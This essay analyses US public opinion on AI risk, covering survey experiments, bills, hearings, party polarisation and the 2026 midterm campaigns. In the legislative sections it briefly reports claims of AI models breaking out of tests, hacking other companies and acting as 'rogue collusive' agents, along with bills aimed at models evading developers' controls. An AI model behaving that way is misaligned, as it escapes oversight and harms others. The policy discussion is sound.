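There is little sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. Distraction would have lowered ratings of those harms, but only one of the seven effects was negative, and the larger June survey didn't reproduce it. Going by the unadjusted p-value, the June result for impact is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4, so any distraction was small. In February, people who read about catastrophe even rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms. In YouGov's spring 2025 polls,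 worries about extinction, deepfakes and less face-to-face contact also rose together.

Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading about catastrophe. This is strong evidence against the idea that fear of extinction displaces people's fears about jobs. But ratings like these might miss a change in what people think or talk about most. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, accepts the result for individuals but leaves open whether extinction fears divert funding or regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and advises readers to assume that claims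 of distraction are generally false.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings about extinction haven't led to lasting public action, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Most of them work for advocacy organisations, and the message that frightens people most may not be the one that gets them to act.

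### How soon advanced AI will arrive

If people become anxious because powerful AI seems close, an early arrival date should worry them more than a late one. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) summarises a test of this by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang on 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each group was given a different date for this (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a fourth group got no date.

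Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about job loss or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three forecasts did make people modestly more concerned about unemployment caused by technology. So reminding people of the threat had some effect, but telling them it would arrive sooner seemed to add little or nothing.

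Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. They suggest that people may have found it more believable. The result may also be due to chance, because with about 600 people in each group, one of three similar effects can easily pass a significance test while the others just miss it.

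These results are evidence against the version of the capability explanation in which people keep track of how close advanced AI is and worry accordingly, but weaker evidence against a version in which people have to see the progress for themselves. In March 2024, respondents saw the forecast for 2026 only as a claim in a survey. People who have since watched AI agents work might take such a forecast more seriously.

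### Seeing what AI can do

Using AI made people less afraid of it in a British experiment from July 2023. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024, *Rage Against the Machine*) gave 1,041 working-age adults three office tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging two opposing arguments, and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Everyone had a ChatGPT account, but only 30% used ChatGPT at least weekly.

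The ChatGPT group were no more likely than the comparison group to expect to lose their jobs to technology. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. The vast majority found ChatGPT useful, so disappointment with it doesn't explain these results. The one worrying exception was among people without a degree, where 14% of the ChatGPT group expected to lose their job because they lacked technological skills, or to someone who had more of them, compared with 6% of the comparison group. Results for smaller groups are less reliable, but this one suggests that some people learnt to fear colleagues who are good with AI.

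People may react differently when they watch AI do their own work than when they encounter it as a helper, as in the British experiment. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for traditional redistribution.

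Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv had either a human manager or an "AI boss" assign tasks to more than 1,500 workers, then surveyed the workers weeks later. According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), having an AI boss made little difference to workers' views on AI in government decisions, but factual information about the technology shifted those views significantly. These views concern one use of AI, though, and someone can oppose that use without being anxious about AI.

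People's main reason for distrusting AI advances varied by field in an experiment described in Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*. In the experiment, 744 members of an American probability panel read about AI advances in language, medicine and relationships, while 747 read about non-AI advances in the same fields. People trusted the AI advances much less, especially in relationships. Fear was the biggest reason for the gap in language, where the AI group had read about ChatGPT. In medicine the main reason was a lack of excitement, and in relationships it was that people saw less benefit to society. Because the comparison group judged other advances, the experiment can't show whether reading about AI made anyone more worried than before.

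### Warnings of job loss

In the best experiment on job warnings, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy just before the 2024 American election. They randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by an imaginary politician, or none. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs. A balanced statement combined the two.

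Among the 3,979 Americans, the pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.3 percentage points and the share who mentioned job losses when explaining their view by 11.5 points. The optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention by 5.7 points. Across all three countries, the pessimistic statement had similar effects (6.7 and 12.1 points), but it did not make people more willing to sign a petition.

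None of the statements significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job. That fits the polls, in which far more Americans expect the number of jobs in the country to fall than fear losing their own. The pessimistic statement increased concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. Similarly, much of the rise in general concern in American polls since 2024 came from people who had been relatively relaxed about AI.

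When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention. The follow-up had about 750 people per group, so it could have missed a difference of less than about 5 points, but it would probably have detected an effect as large as the original. Donald Trump had won the election in the meantime, which may have helped to weaken the effect of a few paragraphs by a fictional politician.

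### AI as a race with China

The evidence on messages about an AI race with China is much older. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment from GovAI's 2018 survey. Researchers told all the respondents that leading analysts believed a U.S.-China AI arms race was beginning. Some then read a short article in which a national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. Another group read a similar warning, along with an appeal from Stephen Hawking to use AI for everyone's good. A comparison group read no article.

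The official's argument for staying ahead barely changed people's preferences, possibly because everyone had already read that a race was under way. Musk's warning caused a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI, while Hawking's appeal had little effect. Many people also saw no conflict between investing more and cooperating with China, since answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05, where −1 would mean complete opposition).

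GovAI measured policy preferences, so its experiment can't show whether talk of a race makes people anxious about AI or distracts them from other dangers. Much has changed since 2018, including the arrival of chatbots and of Chinese models that compete with American ones.

### Following people over time

Panel studies question the same people repeatedly, so they can show whether individuals become more or less worried as they use AI. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) tracked 114 people for more than a year, and they seem to have grown used to AI without coming to like it more. Their average self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87. Their negative attitudes edged up from 3.45 to 3.54 and then fell to 3.17, while their positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65.

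This group was small, and the study had no similar group of non-users for comparison, so something other than using AI may have changed their attitudes. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people become more hostile to AI as they rely on it more. In Annenberg's much larger panel of Americans, average views hardly changed during 2026.

Fear for jobs may be different. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,146 American workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026, without following the same individuals. Workers who used generative AI in their jobs estimated, on average, a 25% chance of losing those jobs to it within two years, compared with 18% among other workers. Among users, each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with a 3.2-point higher estimate, even within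 the same broad occupation and demographic group.

The cause is uncertain, as it is in Gallup's data on frequent users. The researchers think that by using AI, workers learn how much of their job it can do, but people whose work suits AI may simply use it more. The British experiment used random assignment, which can separate these explanations, and found no increase in fear of losing one's job to technology. But its participants used a 2023 chatbot for about half an hour, and all their tasks involved reading or writing. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, the less fearful users were especially likely to use AI for writing, while the more fearful ones were more likely to use it for programming and mathematics. Both results could be right, because the effect of using AI may depend on whether it helps with a person's main skill or replaces it.

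### From survey effects to national trends

A rough calculation shows whether effects of this size could produce the changes in the polls:

change in national share = share of people newly reached × effect on each × proportion of the effect that lasts

The table applies this to the two American effects of the pessimistic job statement.

| Assumption | From the 6.3-point effect | From the 11.5-point effect |
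|---|---|---|
| The message reaches everyone and nothing fades | 6.3 points | 11.5 points |
| It reaches everyone and half the effect lasts | 3.2 points | 5.8 points |
| It reaches half the public and half the effect lasts | 1.6 points | 2.9 points |

Most of these figures are well below the main rises of 11 to 14 points in the polling series from Quinnipiac, YouGov and Pew Research Center (2026). One message could match the smallest of those rises only if it reached the whole country, nobody forgot it, and it had the larger effect found in the experiment.

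The result for extinction warnings is similar, but the conversion to percentage points is less reliable. If answers on Hoes and Gilardi's five-point scale follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.2 points, an average rise of 0.25 points would move about 8% of people across a line near the middle. YouGov's measure of concern about extinction rose by 9 percentage points between December 2024 and spring 2026. The headlines could explain nearly all of that rise if everyone had read them and the effect had lasted, but only about 2 points if they had reached half the public and half the effect had faded.

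Direct use of AI can explain even less. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of adults using chatbots rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026. If use made each new user 10 points less likely to see AI as a threat, the largest effect in the British range, the national share who see it as a threat would fall by only 1.6 points. If use causes the whole 7-point gap in perceived job risk between users and non-users, a 16-point rise in use at work would add about 1 point to workers' average estimate of that risk.

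All these figures assume that a news story persuades people as well as a survey text does, and that answers to a poll question about harm shift as much as answers to the questions in the experiments. A news story probably persuades less, because Battiston and colleagues made participants answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, and news readers face no such check. The figures also leave out the effect of opposing messages. In the United States, the optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention almost as much as the pessimistic one raised it, so the effects of equal exposure to both would nearly cancel out.

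Other assumptions make the figures too low. People hear a warning many times, from sources they trust more than an imaginary politician, and pass it on to friends. The participants had also heard plenty about AI by 2024, so the same messages may have had more effect on people hearing them for the first time in early 2023. If each round of news added 1.6 points and the effects faded no further, seven rounds would produce an 11-point rise, and Americans have certainly seen more than seven alarming stories about AI. But none of these experiments tested whether effects accumulate like this.

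If the effects do fade within two months, concern should fall unless people keep hearing new warnings. In YouGov's polls, expectations of harm from AI hardly fell after June 2025, so either people kept hearing warnings or they were reacting to something with a longer-lasting effect than a survey message.

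## Laws, hearings and campaigns

A single warning about AI seems to lose its effect within about two months, so lasting worry may depend on people who keep repeating such warnings. Politicians are well placed to do that, and their votes, bills and speeches provide a dated record of the harms they said they wanted to prevent. However, they tend to give the reasons they expect to win support, which may not be the ones that matter most to them.

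### The Senate's vote against a moratorium

In May 2025 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested stopping states from regulating AI. States had nearly 100 AI laws in force and were considering almost 1,000 more, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Republicans wrote a ten-year moratorium into President Trump's tax and spending bill, and later made compliance a condition of federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Supporters argued that differing state laws were holding back the industry and making it harder to compete with China, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

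Opponents of the moratorium had many reasons. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, said states were the ones protecting children online and protecting entertainers and authors whose voices and likenesses AI can copy. She also thought the moratorium would weaken state privacy laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Parents whose children had died from online harms asked senators to remove the moratorium. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, defended states' right to make their own rules.

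Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington, spoke mainly about consumers. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she mentioned state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Opponents of the moratorium included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to the same release. Cantwell also objected that the moratorium would shield technology companies from lawsuits, and called it "Section 230 on steroids", after the law that limits platforms' liability for what users post (IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*).

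Jobs and advanced AI were much less prominent. The Consumer Federation of America said the moratorium would disarm the only governments trying to protect "consumers and workers" (CFA, 2025). AI safety advocates called the moratorium a gift to companies wanting to avoid accountability for their products. Neither argument depends on AI escaping human control, and most of the harms that senators described were possible with the AI of 2023.

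On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, but that margin exaggerates how much senators agreed. The weekend before, Blackburn and Cruz had negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for some laws, including ones on children's safety (Gross, 2025, *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*). Cruz said it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn hadn't backed out. After the deal collapsed, even Cruz voted to remove the original version. The head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, said the vote showed how unpopular unregulated AI was with voters. Polls from the period show support for regulation, but a senator could also have voted for removal to protect state powers or because the moratorium was bound to lose.

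### The argument about China

The defeat didn't end the attempt to override state laws. Three weeks later the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. It recommended building data centres faster, exporting American AI to allies and withholding some federal money from states with burdensome AI rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. China was the main justification for these measures, but officials evidently also worried about what the AI systems themselves might do. The Action Plan proposed testing frontier models for national security risks and funding research on how to control AI.

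Trump used the China argument most forcefully in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down so safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. The next day Trump told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were bringing up dangers that wouldn't happen, and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that AI needed some regulation but didn't say what kind.

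A day later Trump posted that there was a disgusting conspiracy against AI and data centres, and that only China would welcome it. He added that the safeguard AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had enough power to deal with companies that broke the law, according to the South Korean report *역겨운 음모, 中만 반겨"⋯트럼프, AI 속도조절론에 발끈* (정, 2026). Garekar writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) that Trump's allies dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving.

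Although Trump rejected a slowdown, his officials were overseeing the most advanced models. By 9 October the administration had set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). In December the force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Democratic bill requiring approval before a model's release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

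Concern about China remained strong in Congress too. In the week that members released two of the toughest AI safety bills so far, lawmakers from both parties harshly questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about whether the company's chips had reached China. Officials therefore don't appear to have given up their fear of China for a fear of AI, or the reverse.

### Loss of control in 2025

Members of Congress had discussed both fears together more than a year earlier. On 25 June 2025, six days before the moratorium vote, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI had to lead. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said nobody should release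 an American or Chinese AI system until they knew it was safe.

California's legislature had acted on such fears even earlier, passing SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions, and would have let the state sue if those models caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. General concern about AI was flat or low in every available poll series at the time, so the legislature wasn't responding to a recent rise in public anxiety.

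Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that December. Both laws respond to fears about AI's capabilities, and both passed during the period when anxiety is commonly said to have risen. But legislators had started on this kind of law before that period, and had weakened it after the veto in California.

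California's definition of catastrophe has since spread to a draft federal bill that Politico obtained in October 2026 and that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Politico found that the wording mirrored California's laws, including SB 53, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic has an obvious interest in how narrowly Congress defines the danger, and its draft would also have overridden some state laws.

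### Children and jobs

Congress moved faster on intimate deepfakes, which almost any image generator can produce. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them. That autumn California became the first state to regulate companion chatbots, after lawsuits over teenagers' suicides.

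Most bills on job loss have been about collecting information. In March 2025 New York began asking employers who announced mass layoffs to state whether AI or automation was a cause. In November Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a Senate bill that would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor. The bill wouldn't protect jobs, but it would produce better figures than employers now volunteer.

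Hawley had introduced two other AI bills in the previous six weeks, both with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. One would require federal testing of advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control, and the other would ban AI companions for minors. Hawley's worry about runaway AI didn't displace his worry about children or workers. The experiments on extinction headlines found the same pattern among the public.

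### The federal proposals of 2026

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft law on the most advanced AI. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

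In July, Obernolte, Trahan and other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size. Obernolte said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States the global leader in AI (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). By mid-September, committees had cleared 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)).

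The number of proposals grew quickly that month. Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote that researchers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and that he had been hearing about an existential threat for years (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

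On 16 September a coalition wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards and independent testing. It cited that summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and warned of "plausibly existential risks". The signatories included groups that specialise in catastrophic risk, but also organisations known for protecting consumers and children: Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies (ARI, 2026).

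A week later Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the most drastic proposal. Their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Sanders had previously concentrated on jobs. In October 2025 he published a report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade.

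Cantwell's emphasis changed even more clearly. In July 2025 she defended state laws on robocalls and deepfakes. By October 2026 she was proposing a framework to address "catastrophic risks and other AI harms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because in 2025 she was defending existing laws. On the day she outlined the framework, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports.

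By 4 December three bills led the field, and all of them would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet federal safety standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. The government could also limit how fast AI capabilities grow, although most of the bill would take 18 months to come into force.
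- Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Targeted News Service carried his press release, which describes the bill's subject as the most advanced and "most dangerous" AI development.
- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent evaluators and set no binding federal safety standards.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford point out that none of the three would override stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. In 2025 Republicans proposed overriding nearly all state AI laws for ten years. The draft of June 2026 would have overridden only laws on model development, and only for three years.

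The table lists the main measures and the harm or goal that each was chiefly about.

| Date | Measure | Form | Main harm or goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | President Biden's order on AI | Executive order, revoked Jan 2025 | Weapons and cyberattacks, but also bias, privacy and jobs |
| Aug 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Vetoed bill | Catastrophe |
| May 2025 | Take It Down Act | Federal law | Intimate images, including deepfakes |
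| Jul 2025 | Removal of the moratorium | Senate vote | Children, artists, consumers, states' rights |
| Jul 2025 | AI Action Plan | Federal policy | Losing the lead to China |
| Sep 2025 | California's SB 53 | State law | Catastrophe, including loss of control |
| Sep 2025 | Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | Federal bill | Loss of control and weapons |
| Oct 2025 | Hawley and Blumenthal's companion bill | Federal bill | Chatbots' effects on children |
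| Nov 2025 | Warner and Hawley's layoffs bill | Federal bill | Job loss |
| Dec 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | State law | Catastrophe |
| Jul 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Catastrophe |
| Sep 2026 | Sanders and Casar's ban | Federal bill | Superintelligence |
| Nov–Dec 2026 | SAFE AI Act | Draft federal bill | Loss of control, public safety, national security |
| Dec 2026 | MONITOR Act | Federal bill | Dangers of the most advanced models |

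The mix of harms these measures addressed changed, mainly in Congress. Measures on catastrophe appear throughout the list, but until the autumn of 2025 most came from the Biden administration and California. By late 2026 the leading federal bills were about frontier models, and none was mainly about job loss. The list doesn't measure what voters wanted, and because it leaves out most state bills and many federal ones, it can't show how much of all AI legislation dealt with each harm.

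### Party differences in concern

Pew's national average has stayed flat, but concern has risen among Democrats and fallen among Republicans. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Among Republicans it fell 9 points from 2023 to 2025, to 50%, according to Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Even if the margin of error for each party was 3 points in both years, the margin on a change would be about 4.2 points, so both changes are probably real. In 2026 the figures were 56% for Democrats and 49% for Republicans, a rise and a fall of about 10 points since 2023.

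Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats under Joe Biden. The gap had closed five months after Trump returned to office, and a year later Democrats were more concerned. The change of president is an obvious explanation, since people may worry less about a technology when their own party is in charge of it. Rutgers University found a similar reversal in confidence in AI between late 2024 and the summer of 2026. Trust in regulation also fits this explanation. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so.

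This explanation doesn't account for the earlier rise, which occurred in both parties. Democrats' concern grew by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while a Democrat was president. Republicans' concern must have grown by a similar amount, since it was 59% in 2023 and the national figure of 37% in 2021 implies that theirs was then somewhere in the 40s. Pew's comparison starts in 2023, so the Republican decline may also have begun before Trump returned to office.

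The two parties' politicians didn't send opposite messages about AI, which makes it less likely that they caused the later split. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy, and far apart only on data centres, at 3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats. Republican voters had also heard warnings about AI from Blackburn, Hawley and many Republican governors.

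If cues from politicians explain why Republicans became less worried about AI, Trump's must have influenced them more than other Republicans' did. That is plausible, because few senators get as much attention as a president. But Republicans may have felt better about the country's direction once their party was in power, and this optimism may have extended to AI. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing people the same statement about AI and attributing it to Trump, to another Republican or to nobody.

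In AP-NORC's poll of late September 2026, 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI, as Labow reports, and 67% disapproved, according to Fortune. Some of that probably reflects opinions of Trump in general. Democrats hadn't gained much from this disapproval. 23% of adults trusted them more than Republicans on AI, while 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

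### Campaign money and the midterms

Groups set up to influence AI policy spent $72.3 million on the 2026 campaigns, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Groups that favoured safety rules or opposed the industry's influence spent $44.4 million, and groups that wanted lighter regulation spent $27.9 million. Both sides received money from AI companies or their leaders. Leading the Future, which wants one federal law to override state laws, relied on money from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which wants binding rules for frontier developers.

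Leading the Future backed three losing candidates in competitive races, and every candidate targeted by two groups hostile to the industry, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, lost. These results may not be a victory for caution, because most of the targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The two groups counted 11 defeats between them, but both included Ohio's Jon Husted, so ten people lost. One was a Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California, whose defeat the national swing can't explain.

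Public First's results are a better guide, because the same network supported candidates from both parties. All four Democrats Gage names won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier-model bills. Four of the five Republicans lost. Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future, won the Florida seat that Public First's Republican, Scott Singer, was seeking. Party seems to have mattered much more than a candidate's position on AI.

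Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election were AI boosters. This is weak evidence that their position on AI hurt them, because Republicans in general tended to be boosters on data centres, and Newsweek didn't compare the losers with Republicans who kept their seats in similar districts.

Surveys of voters seem to contradict each other about how much AI mattered. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) concluded from exit polls that a majority considered data centres a top issue. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). These findings can both be true, because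 a voter can consider AI a major issue and still choose a candidate because of another, such as the cost of living. Buchanan's respondents still wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies.

Data centres were the part of the AI debate that most clearly reached the ballot. Voters sided against them in 40 of 41 local measures, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their communities. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). Merchant's *A generative election* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more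 than 130 races.

In South Carolina, Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline" and accused in advertisements of caring more about a data centre than about the cost of living. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits such anger with helping Democrats in key races, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes their victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. The best-documented part of that campaign was about data centres, household bills and powerful companies, and much less about AI escaping control.

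Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said at a Newsweek event that voters felt the world was moving faster and was less and less in their control, and that they weren't really angry about any one thing AI was doing. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, linked this to old distrust of social media companies and thought that AI executives' own warnings had reinforced it.

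### Whether politicians followed the public

Public concern rose in 2023, but two years later the main fight over AI in Congress was about whether to stop states from regulating it. Even in early 2026, many members of Congress seem to have felt little pressure from voters on the issue. When Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff that spring which three issues would matter most in the midterms, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living and 6% chose AI or data centres. The staff were right to rank the cost of living higher, but they may have underestimated how strongly people felt about data centres.

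Proposals on frontier AI multiplied in September 2026, although answers to Quinnipiac's repeated question about harm had hardly changed since March. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) gives the sponsors' reasons for the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs, a California Democrat, pointed to models that had broken out of tests and hacked other companies, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, cited recent incidents and experts' warnings. Jacobs also said Americans were rightly concerned, so public opinion was part of the argument. But the dates fit a reaction to the incidents and warnings much better than one to new polls.

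Democratic leaders were also trying to make AI matter more to voters. Barack Obama was urging the party to campaign on it by mid-September, according to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). Their efforts might explain some of the increase in liberals' fear of extinction, if the increase came that late.

On data centres, by contrast, candidates mostly followed voters. Local opposition had already grown sharply by the summer, and Superville and Tang report that Republicans as well as Democrats were distancing themselves from data centres while Trump still supported them. Republican candidates were therefore not taking their position from the president.

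Politicians have since disagreed about what voters asked for. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that the midterms showed that the public supports rules on AI, and that her party should deliver them before the next presidential election. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wants his party to offer safeguards that still let America move fast. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, is more cautious. He thinks AI decided few votes outside local contests, but that the large Democratic majorities make strong legislation much more likely. His view fits the exit polls better. Trump would still have to sign any such legislation, unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override his veto.
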